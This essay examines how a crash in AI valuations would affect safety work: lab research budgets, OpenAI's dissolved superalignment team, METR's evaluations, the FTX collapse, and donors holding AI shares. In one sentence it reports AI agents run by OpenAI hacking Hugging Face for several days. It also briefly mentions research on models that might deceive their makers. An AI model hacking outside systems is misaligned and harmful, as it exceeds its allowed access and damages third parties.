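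OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation controls its board. A safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. That power doesn't include setting the research budget, even though the committee needs researchers to determine whether a model is dangerous.

### Four ways of paying for safety work

Whether a piece of safety work survives a shortage of money depends mostly on who wants it.

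| Kind of work | Examples | Who wants it | What would threaten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Blocking misuse, stopping hackers from hijacking an AI agent, reducing false answers | Paying customers | Losing customers |
| Legal compliance | Safety plans and incident reports under SB 53, risk assessments under the EU's AI Act | Governments | Delayed or unenforced rules |
| Long-term research | Working out what happens inside a model, or how to control one much more capable than today's | The lab's own leaders and staff | Any change in the leaders' priorities |
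| Outside testing | Evaluations by independent groups such as METR | Regulators, the public and some lab leaders | Loss of access, or of the testers' donations |

Long-term research is the easiest safety spending to cut. A company that uses Anthropic's Claude to write software would notice within days if the model began deleting files, but it would not notice if Anthropic stopped studying how a 2029 model might deceive its makers. No law requires that research, and its benefits take even longer to appear than those of most safety spending.

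OpenAI has trimmed research even while raising record sums. After its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff last year to concentrate on the chatbot, the company shelved several expensive side projects, including its video generator, Sora, 周 reports. Research into controlling future models may be even easier to cut, because unlike Sora it has no users.

Amodei has long argued that safety can be profitable because labs will compete for customers' trust. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top". The argument has some force for research that benefits customers, who want AI agents that follow instructions. It is weaker for models that a lab uses only internally, because no customer can complain about them.

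Safety work required by law would survive a crash better than voluntary work, but it covers less. A small team can write a safety plan and report incidents, so a lab that cut everything except what the law required could keep meeting SB 53's deadlines while learning nothing new about how its models might fail.

Outside testing costs a lab hardly any money. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic let METR study its internal data for about eleven weeks this autumn and interview its staff, which mainly took up employees' time and risked giving away secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic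 had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions.

A crash would affect outside testing differently from research. A lab saves almost nothing by turning testers away, but a lab trying to close a funding round has a strong reason to avoid a worrying report that month. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk teams have, but it made that promise while it had a great deal of money. A crash could also reduce the testers' own funding, because they depend on donors, some of whom may hold AI shares.

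### When a lab's research computing falls from 100 units to 60

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of research computing power and uses 6 for safety, with 3 for work tied to its products and 3 for long-term research. If a crash leaves it with 60 units for all research, it can divide the loss in several ways.

| What the lab does | Units for safety | Safety's share | Units for other research |
|---|---|---|---|
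| Before the crash | 6 | 6% | 94 |
| Cuts everything by 40 percent | 3.6 | 6% | 56.4 |
| Keeps only the safety work tied to products | 3 | 5% | 57 |
| Protects all safety work | 6 | 10% | 54 |

The amount of computing a lab uses for safety and safety's share of its research computing can move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab uses 6 of its 100 units for safety, and a crash cuts the total to 60. If the lab cuts safety to 4.5 units, safety's share rises from 6 percent to 7.5 percent. The lab could announce that it had raised the share by a quarter in the same year it cut safety work by a quarter. The share rises as long as safety keeps more than 3.6 units. In a boom, if research computing doubles to 200 units and safety grows from 6 to 10, the lab does two-thirds more safety work, yet the share drops to 5 percent.

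It isn't obvious whether the share or the amount of safety spending matters more. If the danger comes from capabilities running ahead of safety, the share matters, and the lab that protects its safety work goes from about 16 units of other research for each unit of safety to 9. If a particular problem takes a certain amount of work to solve, the amount matters, and a lab that keeps safety at a steady 6 percent still loses 40 percent of it. Outsiders couldn't tell these cases apart if a lab published only percentages. But labs have a good reason to keep the amounts private, because rivals would like to know them.

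Neither number shows what kind of safety work is left. Cutting everything by 40 percent leaves 3.6 units, 1.8 of them long-term research, while keeping only the product work leaves 3 units and no long-term research.

The example also assumes that a lab can simply stop buying computing power, but labs rent much of it under long contracts. A lab that still had to pay for its chips would be more likely to move them from research to serving paying customers, so its research computing could fall from 100 units to 60 without the lab canceling any contracts. Contracts like Anthropic's with SpaceX are easier to leave. A lab with few fixed contracts might not have to reduce its research computing at all, because if the rental price of chips fell by 40 percent, 60 percent of the old budget would buy the same 100 units. A lab locked into old prices would have to save somewhere else, and salaries are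 one of the few large costs it could reduce quickly.

### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

The best-documented cut to a lab's safety work was not caused by a shortage of money. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July.

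The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, a fixed amount. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, OpenAI could keep its promise while giving safety only 2 percent of the total.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had given it far less than the promised 20 percent. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its remaining members across the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

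In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI wrote that it had meant the 20 percent for safety work across the company over several years, not for one team. That reading is possible, since OpenAI did a good deal of safety work outside that team. But it makes the promise nearly impossible to check, because nobody outside the company knew the total or what OpenAI counted as safety.

OpenAI was not short of money at the time. Microsoft had agreed to invest billions of dollars in early 2023, and revenue was growing fast. Chips were scarce because the boom had created other uses for them, such as training the next model and serving millions of new users. A safety team can lose computing power in a boom because other uses for it are so valuable, as well as in a crash because the lab can afford less of it.

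OpenAI has broken up other teams since then. In October 2024 it disbanded a group that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for advanced AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team. It has kept many safety researchers, and a team's work can continue after the team is closed. Still, OpenAI closed both teams without a collapse in funding.

Anthropic has also loosened a safety commitment during the boom. Its responsible scaling policy once included a pledge to stop building more capable models if it could not keep them safe, as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, described it. Anthropic dropped the pledge in early 2026, when no similar pledge bound its competitors. Under the new policy, the company publishes a plan for reducing risks and argues its own case that they are under control. Anthropic raised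 $65 billion within months, so it could easily have afforded to keep the old policy, but it was more worried about falling behind.

### Would a crash slow the race?

The best argument for a crash is that it might remove labs' worry about losing to rivals if they slow down alone. It would hit several labs at once, without anyone having to negotiate an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and called on labs to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic has told investors that it will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI helps it build better AI.

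If a crash led investors to stop funding AI labs, OpenAI would have to slow down well before Anthropic, and Alphabet might not have to at all. Chinese labs rely on different investors and might not slow down either. A lab that felt secure in its lead could become more careful, but a rich lab could also be tempted to spend heavily while its competitors were weak, as strong companies often do in a slump.

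Slower training would also provide less extra time than it appears to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Suppose, very roughly, that this help let a lab get twice as much out of each unit of computing power as it had a year earlier. If a crash cut the lab from 100 units to 60, it could still do as much research as 120 units allowed a year earlier. The effect of AI's help is probably smaller than this, because Anthropic's computing power also grew during that year.

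Todd thought that if AI share prices halved, AI might transform the world a couple of years later than it otherwise would. The value of that delay depends on how long safety research needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make a superintelligent AI safe. On that view, a crash would help a little. Amodei is more optimistic about what labs can achieve without a long halt, so two extra years should be worth more on Amodei's view than on Lifland's, provided that safety researchers kept working during that time.

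The safety case for a crash is much stronger if labs protect their safety work while the rest shrinks, but a crash wouldn't itself make them do so. If it cut both capabilities research and long-term safety research by 40 percent, there would be more time to work on safety but fewer people doing that work.

Lower chip prices and salaries could make up for part of the loss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. If a crash drove other users out of the market, the labs might take much of the spare capacity, but universities and nonprofits could also rent some of it for much less than they pay now. If their own income held up, they could also hire researchers they can't compete for today.

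### Revenue, releases and departures

A lab that can no longer rely on investors has to earn more from customers quickly. People at OpenAI blamed part of its flat revenue this autumn on weak sales of GPT-6.2, which it released in November. The company wants to triple its revenue next year, partly through advertising. A lab in that position has a strong incentive to release its next model early and spend less time testing it.

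Weak demand might also relieve the pressure to hurry, as low prices did in American metal mines, but probably not at a lab that depends on investors. Such a lab can win back customers and investors with an impressive model, whereas a mine can't raise the price of copper by digging faster. The pressure would be weaker at Alphabet, which doesn't need to impress outside investors to pay its staff.

Departures are harder to predict. Labs pay their researchers largely in shares, so a crash amounts to a pay cut, and the people with the best offers elsewhere tend to leave first. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the day it went public (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The price closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and was about $92 a week later. That is still above the $83 that investors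 paid in the offering, so most of the staff have had little reason to leave yet. OpenAI's employees have no public market to sell in, and the company has cut the valuation it is seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

Safety researchers may be less sensitive to pay than others, if Leicht is right that many leading AI researchers work out of conviction. That conviction can also make them leave when they think a lab has stopped supporting their work, as Leike did in 2024. He joined Anthropic the same month to do similar research, and within months Sutskever had raised $1 billion for a new lab, so their departures moved some of the work to other companies without ending it. After a crash, fewer labs would be hiring, and few investors would back a new one with no product. Some researchers could live on the proceeds of shares they had already sold, while others would have to look for work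 at nonprofits that would be seeking money from the same shrunken group of donors.

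## Safety groups paid for by AI wealth: the FTX collapse and today's donors

Nonprofits do much of the outside checking of frontier labs, and people who got rich from technology shares pay for most of it. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze the breach, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received $36 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving the previous November. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

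A crash in these donors' wealth would therefore affect safety work that no lab pays for. This already happened once, on a smaller scale, when the crypto exchange FTX failed in 2022.

### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the most useful ways to help others. AI safety is one of the movement's main causes. FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, and it had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune (2022).

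The fund tried to move money quickly. It gave more than 100 outside people budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars to recommend grants, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were in AI, but they made up only $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. The outside recommenders chose 60 of the 76, averaging less than $200,000 each. Many recipients were probably individuals or new projects with few reserves.

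In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. On November 11 FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund's staff announced that they had resigned and that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

It is unclear how much of the $160 million had reached its recipients. ABI (2023), a bankruptcy institute, summarized a Reuters report that some university researchers never got their promised money, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. Another Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future, paused the payments it had promised the news organization ProPublica for April 2023 and April 2024.

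Grantees could also lose money they had already received. Under American law, a bankrupt company's estate can often recover payments from the two years before it failed if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return, as is typical of a charitable grant. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant. FTX's estate later investigated $6.5 million that the exchange had paid to the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit.

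### How the other funders responded

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was the obvious replacement. It invited the fund's affected grantees to apply for help and spent $753,162 on career-transition support for individuals, not counting its grants to organizations. But its main donors had also lost wealth. Most of its money came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Meta, Facebook's parent, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. In July of that year, months before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to global health charities from $500 million to $350 million because the market had fallen.

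Smaller funds ran short of money next. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had received about 45 percent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that passed its quality test, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). That July it had just under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending. Some people had left jobs to start safety projects when money was plentiful, so more applicants were now competing for less money.

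The shortage did not last. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

### Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists expected giving for 2026 that adds up to almost $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. The total counts some money twice, because one funder may give through another, and several of the figures are guesses. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In AI safety, however, they still rely too heavily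 on Coefficient.

Coefficient depends on AI valuations in several ways. Its largest source of money is still Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Any Meta shares the foundation still owns are partly a bet on AI, because Meta is a hyperscaler. The couple also invested early in Anthropic, and last year they moved that stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Coefficient itself has promised a malaria charity some of the equity it holds from AI and biosecurity investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient has not published how much of its donors' wealth is in each of these holdings. In 2025 it also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, as Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

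The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer on paper and depends on a single company. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to the tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights give the foundation more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a milestone, so they could be worth little or nothing in a crash.

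The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The grants cover disease research and other causes as well as AI. The bulletin's estimate for AI safety in 2026 is $250 million.

An 80 percent fall would still leave the foundation's equity worth about $28 billion, enough for decades of grants at $1 billion a year. But the shares would be hard to sell, because OpenAI is not publicly listed and was struggling to close a funding round this autumn. To raise cash in a crash, the foundation would have to offer shares to the same investors who had just turned the company down.

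### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's listing in November created three more pools of money, all in its own shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes the terms of each. The company put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff take part in a donation program in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, but Anthropic told investors that these pledges are voluntary and revocable.

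| Source of money | Value | Value if the shares halved | Sold or paid out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $84 billion at most | Several hundred million dollars paid |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $35 billion | No payout schedule announced |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | About $66 billion | $33 billion | Most staff cannot sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
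| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | $56 billion | Founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

The Anthropic rows use the $83 offering price, and the staff figure relies on a press estimate of employee pledges. These numbers change fast. The founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price in October, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and $112 billion about three weeks later.

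Even the halved figures are far larger than the whole AI safety field's annual spending, but the donors have not said how much will go to safety. The gifts Anthropic has already announced include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Staff may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

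Unlike Bankman-Fried's, this wealth rests on companies with real revenue, as The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* points out. A fall in share prices would shrink future grants but would not give anyone a claim on past ones unless there was also fraud.

Safety groups risk growing before new donors' money arrives. Coefficient is expanding them now, partly to prepare them for an influx of new donors, though it says nobody knows how much money will come or when. Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three. Those grants would carry both groups through a short slump. But if AI shares were still low when the grants ran out, the larger groups would be asking poorer donors for larger sums, as the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants did in 2023.

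### Todd's spiral

Benjamin Todd argued in 2024 that donations, public credibility and morale could fall together. Many safety donors hold AI shares, and a crash in AI would probably come when other shares and crypto were falling too, so donors might see their capital halve. At the same time, people who had warned about AI might look foolish. Project cuts and hostile press coverage would hurt morale, and demoralized people would fall out in public, attracting more coverage.

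He expected the loss of funding to be smaller than in 2023. His advice to safety organizations was to have a plan for it.

FTX gives Todd's argument some support, since effective altruism's money and reputation collapsed in the same month. But the damage to its reputation came from a fraud by one of its best-known supporters, and a fall in Nvidia's share price would not repeat that. The recovery in giving also suggests that the spiral can stop, though it stopped during a boom in technology shares that helped pay for the recovery. Todd's argument has become stronger in one respect since he made it, because the expected new donors hold a much larger share of their wealth in AI than Moskovitz and Tuna did.

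### Does a crash reduce the need for money?

If a crash slowed AI down, as Todd expected, the danger would fall along with the donations. Some donors hold AI shares for this reason. The strategy, called mission hedging, is to own assets that pay most when money would do the most good.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks a boom and a bust are equally likely. If it holds AI shares, it would have $160 million in a boom or $40 million in a bust. If it holds cash, it would have $100 million either way. Suppose also that dangerous models arrive sooner in a boom, so $1 million does two units of good then and one in a bust. The shares would produce 320 units in a boom or 40 in a bust, an average of 180. Cash would produce 200 or 100, an average of 150. Holding the shares as a hedge therefore does more good on average, even though they are worth no more than the cash on average.

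Now suppose money does twice as much good in a bust. The shares produce 160 units of good in a boom or 80 in a bust, an average of 120, while cash still averages 150.

It isn't clear whether safety funding would do more good in a boom or a bust. It might do more in a boom because there would be less time to prepare. But in a bust, chips and researchers would be cheaper and other donors would have left. Funders may also be unable to spend all their money in a boom. Coefficient already says that staff time is its main constraint. When Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, asked how exposed safety funders were to a crash, one person replied that funding might be worth much less if one happened anyway (Chen, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026).

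The hedge also fails if share prices fall while AI keeps improving, as seemed to happen in November. Todd admitted this was possible. Some of his readers argued for the opposite portfolio. They said that anyone who thinks AI can't be made safe without a long slowdown should hold assets that rise when AI shares fall, because the money would be useful only in a slowdown.

### Donors who lose money when safety campaigns succeed

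One of Todd's readers compared safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil companies. A donor with AI shares might hesitate to support a pause in AI development that would destroy the fortune they meant to give away.

Todd replied that selling would be very expensive. If AI transformed the economy, AI companies might grow from 5 percent of a share index to more than half of it, and someone who had moved into the index would miss over 90 percent of the gains. Another reader suggested holding the shares through a foundation or donor-advised fund to reduce the donor's personal gain. The first reader answered that a person who hopes to give away a billion dollars is still biased. Todd shared this worry and said he felt uneasy about keeping the shares. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic stake removes the personal profit but not the bias that comes from hoping to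 give the money away.

A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's valuation would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, roughly ten times what Coefficient will commit to AI safety this year. Investors sold AI shares on November 5 partly because they feared new restrictions, so a successful campaign for a strict law could cost its funders more than they spent on it.

Some donors with AI holdings do pay for campaigns to regulate AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Donors' holdings may bias their giving in a less visible way, by steering money toward technical research that the labs welcome. They could also affect evaluators that depend on donations, such as METR, since the money for a grant from an Anthropic founder's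 shares would come from a company METR assesses. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises this worry about safety funding in general, but it was written without knowledge of what conflict-of-interest rules Coefficient already has.

### Could governments fill the gap?

The essay also offers the counterargument that government money is growing and that older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund AI safety. Those foundations' wealth has little to do with any one AI company. But their AI programs are small next to Coefficient's, and so are the government institutes that test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, and Coefficient committed around four times that in August 2026 alone.

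Berger says the institutes have struggled to keep staff. A crash might help, because labs would hire less and pay less. If the bust were limited to the AI sector and tax revenue mostly held up, a government that acted quickly could hire good researchers cheaply.

An economy-wide crash would be harder on public budgets, but not always at first. Five months after Lehman Brothers failed, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health about $10 billion in extra research money as part of its stimulus law. Four years later, automatic spending cuts took 5 percent from the agency's budget. Britain had no comparable burst of research spending, and in 2010 it froze its science budget for four years, which amounted to a cut after inflation. The NIH already had thousands of grant applications waiting when Congress passed the stimulus, whereas an AI institute with a small staff would struggle to spend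 a sudden increase well.

A crash could affect California, which enforces SB 53, more directly. The state's budget relies heavily on income tax from people who sell shares, and its revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by about two-thirds after the 2000 crash. Many of the people who would owe that tax today work for AI companies.
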